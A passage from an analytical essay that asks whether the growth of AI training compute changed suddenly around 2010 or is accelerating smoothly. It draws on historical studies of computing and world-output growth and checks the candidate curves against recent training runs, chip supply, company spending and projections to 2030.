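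Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate. Nagy and colleagues found that the points did not follow a straight line. They also found that neighbouring points were not independent, because a technology that is ahead of its trend in one year is usually still ahead a few years later. A standard regression treats those years as independent evidence, which makes its estimates look more certain than they are. Nagy and colleagues therefore used a model in which errors close together in time are correlated.

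They also added a parameter for the shape of the curve, which is zero for a simple exponential and negative for a hyperbola. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so they rejected a constant growth rate. The dates at which the hyperbolas reach infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

The study then compared two accelerating curves, a hyperbola and a double exponential, with a kinked exponential whose break point was estimated from the data. The kinked exponential scored better than the hyperbola on BIC in five of the six series, even though it has one more parameter. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three shapes, so the study established that growth had sped up but not whether it did so at a single break or continuously.

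Nagy and colleagues still objected to the kink, arguing that it would probably predict badly unless someone could explain the change of rate, because an analyst who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third. This objection is weaker for training compute because the change has an explanation. Around 2010, developers began to use more chips and longer runs each year.

### A break in the 1940s

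An earlier study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), found a clear step in calculation speed. It compared 253 devices, from clerks with pencil and paper to the computers of 2006. The best-fitting date for a change of trend was 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Around that time, engineers were replacing mechanical calculators with electronic computers.

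Nordhaus also estimated a separate growth rate for each decade after the war. The table converts his results to yearly growth factors for computations per dollar, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01x |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57x |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53x |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44x |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24x |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10x |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84x |

The early data are poor. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. That is a large error when the whole improvement from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1930s was only about tenfold. But a factor of three equals less than three years of growth at the post-war rate, so errors of that size could not have created the break.

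As with training compute, finding a break does not by itself rule out smooth acceleration. The decade figures are better evidence against it, because growth was faster in 1945–1955 than in any of the next three decades. The declines from one decade to the next are not statistically significant on their own, and Nordhaus could not explain them. The increases in 1945 and 1985 clearly are significant, so his series looks more like two sudden increases in the growth rate than smooth acceleration.

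Nagy and colleagues probably could not tell the shapes apart because they had fewer data points and allowed for correlated errors. In their model, a slow stretch lasting decades can count as one long deviation from a smooth curve.

The investor Steve Jurvetson drew the opposite conclusion from a similar chart. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he argued that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars had meaningfully changed the long-term trend in computing. He also told Nagy and colleagues that people can support almost any story by choosing where to divide such a series.

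Faster growth in computations per dollar may explain the weak sign of acceleration in training compute before 2010. In Nordhaus's figures, computations per dollar grew by 0.16 OOM a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 0.28 afterwards. The training compute of notable models grew by about 0.14 OOM a year before 1980 and 0.25 from 1980 to 2009. If budgets for training runs stayed roughly flat, cheaper computing alone would produce about this pattern. The match could be partly luck, because the pre-1980 training figure is very uncertain. If the match is real, the early acceleration came from hardware and would not have continued after 2010, when chips improved at roughly their old pace.

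### Kurzweil's rising exponential rate

Ray Kurzweil made the boldest case for smooth acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he claimed that the growth rate of computing is itself growing exponentially. When Nagy and colleagues compared models, his double exponential ranked third, but the results were close, and they thought it might still prove the best predictor.

Later data give little support to a double exponential. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* extended the data on calculations per dollar and found that growth was still exponential, but it did not test for acceleration. Growth in other measures had slowed. Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. The capacity of memory chips (DRAM) had doubled every 18 months for two decades, but it doubled only once from 2006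 to 2010. Epoch AI put growth in performance per dollar at 1.49x a year since 2023, below Nordhaus's rates for 1985–2006. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different hardware, but under a double exponential the growth rate should have increased greatly.

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "exponential". When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi denied that computing had followed exponential trends, Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had denied that computers had improved much at all. According to MIRI, Tuomi meant growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used the term very loosely.

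### World output as a sequence of growth modes

The economic debate covers a much longer period. Hanson, whose formula for combining two exponentials appeared earlier, fitted models to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He treated history as a series of "growth modes", each with its own constant rate, and joined them in two ways: one model adds four exponentials, and the other uses three and lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

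| Mode | Doubling time in the sum of four | Became the largest | Doubling time with three modes | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | – | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the three modes. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

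The two versions fit almost equally well but imply different histories. In one, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years and overtakes the old one in 1903. In the other, it doubles every six years and doesn't overtake the old one until 2020. Hanson preferred the second version, partly because he found the 58-year mode hard to interpret, as it seemed only to make the transition to industry more gradual.

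A sum of exponentials, taken literally, also requires every mode to have existed from the beginning. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, pointed out that the industrial revolution would then have been under way, too small to notice, among our ape-like ancestors. Before about 1400, a mode that doubles every 15 years and made up half of world output in 1903 would have been smaller than one person's output. Hanson's modes are therefore better read as a description of growth than as a mechanism for it.

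### World output as a hyperbola

The economist Michael Kremer and Roodman started from the mechanism mentioned earlier, in which a larger population or economy produces more new ideas. Since everyone can use an idea once it exists, growth should speed up as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is population or output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures the strength of the feedback. The previous section used the same formula for spending on training runs, so growth is again hyperbolic whenever *B* is above zero.

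Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) used population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, the paper estimated *B* at 1.22 for the period up to 1960, so a tenfold larger population grows about 17 times as fast. Roodman used 36 estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found a *B* of 0.55, so a tenfold larger economy grows about 3.5 times as fast. The hyperbola fitted earlier to the two averages for training compute has a *B* of only 0.064, so a tenfold rise in compute would speed up growth by about 16%.

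Roodman's model also includes random shocks, such as a plague or an early invention, whose effects carry into later growth. It predicts each observation from the one before, and most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted range. The median predicted date for economic output to reach infinity was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast.

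The remaining errors follow a pattern. Output was increasingly far above the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen increasingly far below them since 1960. The hyperbola therefore doesn't capture how sudden the industrial revolution was or how steady growth has been recently. Roodman's median date for infinite output was also 2031 with data up to 2000, and 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047.

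### Why the hyperbola fits badly in one study and well in the other

Hanson and Roodman measured fit differently. Hanson compared every point with a single curve spanning all two million years. If the economy falls behind that curve for several centuries, every observation from that period counts against the curve. Roodman's model starts again from each new observation, so a past setback does not count repeatedly.

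The choice of error model matters more than the number of parameters. Hanson's sum of exponentials has eight parameters and a hyperbola has three, so with 54 observations the sum's BIC penalty would be about 20 points larger. Its better fit would improve its BIC by roughly 185 points if the errors were independent. But Hanson found that the main errors were fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they were far from independent and the true advantage must be much smaller. Roodman did not fit a sequence of modes with his own error model, so the two studies do not provide a direct comparison.

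In the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a critique of the hyperbolic view, Roodman argued that nobody can judge how well a model fits the data without stating what kinds of error are allowed, because with an unrestricted error term even the outline of the Manhattan skyline would "fit" the history of population.

The same choice arises for training compute. Epoch AI's comparisons treat AI models as independent, which is reasonable for academic systems from different laboratories but less reasonable for frontier models, because one company often trains several on the same cluster. Correlated errors would make the slowdown around 2018 somewhat less certain than its BIC lead suggests.

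### Can such poor early data decide?

Garfinkel doubted that the data are good enough to show whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution. Among the alternatives to hyperbolic growth, he favoured one in which growth in each earlier era was irregular but stayed below a rough maximum, rather than being cleanly exponential.

The early figures for world output are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC, and filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship observed from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. Researchers have often copied or adjusted earlier population estimates, so those estimates are not independent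 of one another. Roodman used an uncertainty range of ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for AD 1 and still ±25% for 1700.

Changing a single population estimate could eliminate the first of Hanson's growth modes. Hanson had only two estimates from before 10,000 BC, and one of them was half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source and found an apparent arithmetic error. The source's own figures for land area and population density give 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC. If that figure were right, the population would have shrunk over the later part of the hunting era, instead of growing slowly and steadily as in Hanson's first mode.

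Roodman responded to the objection by varying the early data. Lowering the old figures in line with their uncertainty reduced *B* from 0.55 to 0.49 and moved the median date at which projected output becomes infinite from 2047 to 2050. Raising them gave 0.62 and 2043. Growth has also clearly sped up in the better-documented past. By Hanson's figures, world output took about a century to double in 1750 and about 15 years by 2000.

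These replies show that growth accelerated, but not that it did so smoothly. Changing all the early figures in the same direction hardly alters the pattern of growth within the early period, and that pattern is what would distinguish a hyperbola from a series of steps. The speed-up since 1750 doesn't distinguish them either, because Hanson's modes include it too. In the same discussion, Roodman accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". When fitted only to data up to 1700, his model gave a probability of about 10% to output as high as that of 1820, so the actual outcome was mildly surprising but doesn't refute the model.

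The record of training compute has the same weakness. The average growth rates before and after 2010 differ too much for data errors to explain, but a few early systems, such as Theseus and Google's two models from 2007, largely determine whether growth appears to have been accelerating before then.

### Enough steps can imitate any curve

If an analyst may add as many steps in the growth rate as necessary, no smooth curve can fit much better than the resulting series of straight lines. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the growth rate of training compute had risen linearly from 1952 to 2022 by 0.0136 OOM a year each year. Two joined straight lines can stay within about 1 OOM of the resulting compute curve for all 70 years, and four can stay within about 0.25 OOM. Individual models scatter around the trend by about 1.8 OOM, so telling the curve from the lines would take a large and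 evenly spread sample.

BIC's penalty for extra parameters only partly corrects for this, because it doesn't measure whether a new step corresponds to a real event. Hanson's 58-year mode improved the fit enough to be included, but he could not say what it was. A step is more convincing when independent evidence supports it, as the arrival of electronic computers does for 1944. For training compute, the growth in chip-hours and the switch to deep networks support a step around 2010.

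A good fit does not show what causes a smooth curve either. Kremer and Roodman derived the hyperbola from feedback between ideas and growth, and Karev derived it from a mixture of groups that each grow at a constant rate. Nagy and colleagues derived it without feedback, by assuming that each record-breaking device appears only once the last of many separate requirements is met, and that the waiting times have an upper limit.

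A history of steps also doesn't imply that growth will stay at its present rate. In Hanson's preferred version, each growth mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and if that pattern continues, the next would double output in about two weeks. Roodman noted that further steps at that pace would follow so quickly that they too would amount to a singularity. For training compute, a sudden change in 2010 is a reason to expect a constant rate only until something causes another change.

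### Where the comparison with training compute breaks down

World output is the sum of billions of people's work, so individual decisions mostly average out, but frontier training compute depends on the budgets of a few organisations. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 helped raise the training compute record 36-fold in less than a year, while world output took 19 years to double after 2000. Steps are therefore more likely in training compute than in world output, and a single step is weaker evidence of the long-term trend.

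The feedback also differs from that in Kremer's argument, which works because people can reuse an idea for free. A company that spends its money on a training run has to raise more for the next one, and its investors may refuse. Spending could fall within a year, whereas economies rarely lose knowledge. Spending on one training run also cannot keep growing faster than the world economy indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed total world output.

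Progress in computing hardware depends less directly on any single budget. Jurvetson even called the pace of innovation independent of the economy. That could not be true of training compute, even if it were true of chips, because training compute depends on how many chips developers pay for.

Relying on a few organisations lets researchers check an explanation for the growth of training compute against evidence about its causes. Companies report their spending, chip makers report their sales, and some developers disclose how long they trained a model and on how many chips. Hanson and Roodman could hardly make such checks for the Stone Age, because nobody can find out how many people lived in 750,000 BC.

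## Later training runs, chip supply and spending as tests

A sudden change around 2010 and a mild acceleration both fit the data up to 2022, but they predict different growth afterwards, so later training runs can be used to test them. This has become harder because developers of the largest models now rarely publish their training compute. Chip sales, data centres and company spending offer indirect evidence, but none of them measures the compute used in a single training run.

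### Forecasting GPT-4 from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI made a retrospective forecast of the training compute of the two largest models of 2023. It started from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and came out in late May 2020, and extrapolated at 4x and 5x a year. The 3x and 7x columns below apply the same calculation to the rounded growth rates that Epoch AI estimated using only data from before GPT-3.

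| Model | 3x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year | 7x a year | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Both estimates fall between the 4x and 5x forecasts. But the forecast rates came from data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the agreement is partly circular.

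A forecast made in June 2020 would have had to extend either the slower trend for notable models or the faster one for frontier models, and by December 2023 the two forecasts differ by a factor of 20. The predictions of an exponentially rising growth rate also fall within that range. The retrodiction therefore supports continued rapid growth but cannot show whether the growth rate was constant.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

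Two later models extend the test. Training Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). The New York Times put its training at nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026).

The next table starts every curve at GPT-3 and applies the growth rates from the earlier worked example, which used only the averages for 1952–2010 and 2010–2022.

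| Model | Estimate | Kink | Rate rising linearly | Rate rising exponentially | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10³¹ |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | about 10³⁷ |

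The kink's prediction is the closest every time, although it is too high by a factor of more than three for GPT-6 Astra. The hyperbola's prediction was already too high by a factor of about 30 for GPT-4. The prediction from an exponentially rising growth rate is off by a factor of about 140 for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than the error Epoch AI allows for even its least certain estimates.

However, starting from GPT-3 favours the kink, because GPT-3 had just raised the compute record 36-fold in less than a year, and growth measured from such a high point looks slow. If the calculation starts from the September 2019 record, just before that jump, the kink predicts 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the linearly rising rate predicts 1.3 × 10²⁷ and the exponentially rising rate predicts 1.4 × 10²⁸. The linear prediction is then the closest, and the exponential one is too high by a factor of only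 14.

Comparing growth between successive models depends less on the starting point. Compute grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, 4.3x from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4, and about 1.8x from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. Over the same intervals, growth would have risen from 5.4x to 5.8x and 6.0x under the linear shape, and from 7.0x to 8.9x and 10x under the exponential shape. The estimates show no sign of such a rise, but the last interval is only 14 months long, so an error of a factor of 3 in the estimate for GPT-6 Astra could put growth in that interval anywhere from 0.7x to 4.8x a year.

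OpenAI has released enough about its hardware for a rough check of that estimate. Its president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. They were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Epoch AI counts a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s, the previous generation. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so:

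- 100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% utilisation = 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- 10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁷ seconds, or about four months

Four months is a plausible length for a training run. At the same speed, the run predicted by the kink would take 13 months, the one predicted by the linear shape nearly five years, and the one predicted by the exponential shape 44 years. OpenAI may have used somewhat more chips, or lower-precision numbers that roughly double the speed, but neither would make the exponential prediction plausible.

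This check covers only OpenAI, and another company may have trained a larger model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The higher score doesn't prove that Anthropic used more compute, but it is a reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra used the most.

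The growth rate in Parekh's longer comparison depends heavily on the choice of first model. OpenAI's training compute rose about fifty-million-fold from GPT-1, in 2018, to GPT-6 Astra, or 9x a year. But it rose about 17,000-fold in the first two years, to GPT-3, and only about 3,000-fold in the next six. GPT-1 was a small experiment, so the early growth mostly reflects OpenAI catching up with what existing hardware allowed.

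### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The largest model is no longer necessarily the best one. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed better on many tasks but probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI trained its models.

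Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers improve its behaviour and problem-solving, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training algorithm updates its parameters based on the successful attempts. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

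Around September 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning models" changed how developers could best use compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can now spend $20 million and $2 million.

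That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't use the new methods on an equally large model. According to Epoch AI, doing so would have taken more experiments and more post-training data than OpenAI had time for. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over that period. The trend for the largest models continued partly because of models that were not the best performers, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

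Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then raise total compute almost in proportion. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-6 Astra used about five times as much, so the prediction was right.

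The drop in training compute at GPT-5 is weak evidence against smooth acceleration. A real slowdown would count against any accelerating curve, but OpenAI found a way to improve performance with less training compute, and its total use of compute kept growing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Estimates without disclosure

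Most training compute figures on Our World in Data's chart of notable models are now indirect estimates, not figures from the developers. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that these estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. They argue that companies, which already have the numbers, should have to publish them.

An error of that size affects the growth rate less over a long period than a short one. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were wrong by a factor of 30, annual growth since GPT-3 would be between 2.1x and 6.2x, instead of about 3.6x. That range is consistent with both a constant rate and a mild acceleration, but not with the exponentially rising rate when the comparison starts from GPT-3.

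Estimates of a single company's largest training run can differ by a factor of ten. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI was the only developer that some observers thought might have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while others put its run closer to 10²⁶ FLOP. A difference that large can make a steady trend look like a sudden jump or a stall.

Some compute estimates are also inferred from performance. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This method works only if the relationship between compute and performance is stable. When reasoning methods cut the pre-training needed for a given score tenfold, the resulting estimate could be too high. A series full of such estimates could then show compute growing steadily, or even accelerating, when only performance was improving.

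Reinforcement learning also makes the operation-counting formula less useful. The formula multiplies the number of parameters by the length of the training text, which works well for pre-training. But the compute used in reinforcement learning depends on how many answers the model generated and how long they were, which outsiders seldom know. The hardware method still works in principle if the developer reveals how long the run lasted.

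Deciding which compute to count is a harder problem. Epoch AI notes that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Counting the large model's training would greatly increase the smaller model's total, and excluding it could leave out most of the compute behind the result. The AlphaGo estimates have the same problem with simulated games, but here it may affect a whole generation of models.

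Training compute excludes the compute a company uses for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users. If these uses take up a growing share of the company's compute, its largest training run will grow more slowly than its total computing capacity. The largest run can then grow faster for a few years if that share falls again, even if capacity grows no faster. Either shift would change the growth of training compute but provide little evidence about its long-term rate.

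### Chip sales and data centres

Chip supply is easier to track because manufacturers report revenue. Epoch AI converts their sales to H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. Its analysis of chip production found that computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x.

Epoch AI describes this as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to chips sold each quarter. A newer fit, which Bogaart and colleagues summarise, shows quarterly sales growing 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The earlier fit includes the 2023 surge, in which the Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's records rose from about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 to about 693,000 a year later.

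The sharp growth in 2022 and 2023 looks more like a temporary surge than a lasting acceleration when compared with an older estimate from Epoch AI, although the two series measure different things. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. The surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when demand jumped and Nvidia had a new chip to sell.

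Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests any slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

Quarterly chip sales are better than the installed stock for detecting an acceleration, because the stock reacts more slowly to changes like these. Suppose sales grow sixfold every year, and then their growth slows to 2.5x a year. If no chips wear out, the installed stock still grows 3.1x in the first slower year and 2.7x in the second.

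Neither series measures the size of a single training run, because developers can change the share of their chips they use for one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents around the end of that year. The 100,000 Blackwell chips used to train GPT-6 Astra equal about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a seventh of that total.

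Training compute can outgrow chip supply only until the largest run uses all of a developer's chips. If a developer's computing capacity grows 2.5x a year and its runs get 1.4x longer each year, training compute can grow 5x a year only if the largest run's share of the chips also rises 1.4x a year. Starting from a seventh, that share would reach 100% in about five years. If training compute grew 10x a year, the rate the exponential shape implies for 2026, it would take less than two years. A developer that gets chips faster than the market as a whole would have more time.

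The capacity of a single site sets a tighter limit, since training across several data centres is less efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, found that growth in training compute has relied mainly on larger machines. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Colossus 1 in Memphis was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's dashboard now lists Colossus 2 with 1.5 million.

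At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in four months, six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The small increase in compute from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra therefore does not show that developers have run out of hardware, and one large run could bring the record back to the kink's trend line. That run would also look like an acceleration to anyone measuring from GPT-6 Astra.

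### What companies spend on compute

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute is growing about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If each dollar also buys 1.49x as much computation every year, their computing capacity is growing about 6x and 4.5x a year. These rates fall on either side of Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year for the training compute of frontier language models.

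The match is less impressive than it looks, because the spending totals cover experiments and inference as well as training, and OpenAI's estimated spending on research and training compute rose only 1.8x from 2024 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, but it could use a large increase in that budget to serve users and leave its training runs unchanged.

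Anthropic's faster growth is not evidence that the whole industry is accelerating. The company had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, so it may be catching up, as language models did before 2020.

A single average also can't show whether spending grows faster as it gets larger. Anthropic's annual rate of spending has risen about 90-fold since 2023. With the weak feedback considered earlier, where *b* = 0.1, that increase would multiply the growth rate, in orders of magnitude a year, by 1.57. Researchers could detect such a rise in quarterly accounts covering several years if they could separate spending on training from spending on inference.

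Developers also depend on outside money. Epoch AI cites a December 2025 projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors would have to cover more than half of its costs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) still concludes from Anthropic's building plans that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. This supports continued growth for now, but it isn't evidence that the growth rate is rising.

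### Projections to 2030

Most published projections assume that growth will stay constant or slow down. On its dashboard, Epoch AI describes the main trends as likely to continue through 2030, but it also says that the limit on the length of training runs could slow growth after 2027. Epoch AI's projection of how many large models developers will release uses conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, which differ in how fast investment in the largest run grows.

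An older projection treats the period since 2010 as an interruption. In 2022, Epoch AI assumed that compute would at some point return from doubling every six months to doubling about every 20 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law. The reasoning was that spending on training cannot outgrow the economy forever. How long it can do so depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper:

| Scenario | Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Further years of fast growth from 2022 | Weight |
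|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years, plus gains from specialised chips | 12 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years, plus larger gains from specialised chips | 18 | 5% |

The return is gradual. Epoch AI combined the fast growth rate, *g*₁, and the slow one, *g*₂, in a weighted geometric mean:

*g*(*t*) = *g*₁^*w* × *g*₂^(1 − *w*), with *w* = exp[−(*t* − 2022)² / 2(*R* − 2022)²]

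Here *R* is the "reversion date". Epoch AI says *w* falls to ½ at that date, but the formula gives 0.61. With doubling times of six and 20 months, training compute would still grow about 2.4x in the year *R*, so growth would have slowed less by then than the name implies.

The median projection for the largest model in 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. That was reasonable at the start of the year, when Gemini Ultra's training compute was among the highest known, but in July Grok 4 used more than three times the upper limit. For 2030, the median was 5 × 10²⁸, with an interval of 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. GPT-6 Astra has already passed the lower end of that interval. Epoch AI called these figures projections of past trends rather than predictions.

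The table below compares what each reading projects, starting from 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026. The costs are based on Epoch AI's estimate of about $500 million for Grok 4 and an assumed 1.49x yearly improvement in computation per dollar.

| Assumption | Growth a year | Largest run at the end of 2030, in FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate return to the pre-2010 rate | 1.5x | 5 × 10²⁷ | $600 million |
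| Runs stop getting longer after 2027 | 4.8x, then 3.4x | 3 × 10²⁹ | $35 billion |
| Kink at 2010 | 4.4x | 6 × 10²⁹ | $70 billion |
| Recent frontier language trend | 5x | 1 × 10³⁰ | $120 billion |
| Rate rising linearly | 6.2x, rising to 7.1x | 4 × 10³⁰ | $400 billion |
| Rate rising exponentially | 11x, rising to 18x | 9 × 10³¹ | $10 trillion |

The training run in the last row would not be possible without an economic transformation. It would cost ten times the annual investment in AI infrastructure, which was approaching $1 trillion in May 2026. Epoch AI judged that even a marked acceleration in the production of compute would require dramatic economic changes, and a run of this size would require far larger ones.

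The linear shape is harder to dismiss. It implies a $400 billion training run, which would be extraordinary. If that run lasted a year, it would need a cluster about 190 times as large as Colossus 2, but the record for a single site would grow about 140-fold by then if it kept doubling every seven months. By the end of 2030, the linear shape and the kink differ by a factor of about six, which is less than the possible error in the estimate for one undisclosed model.
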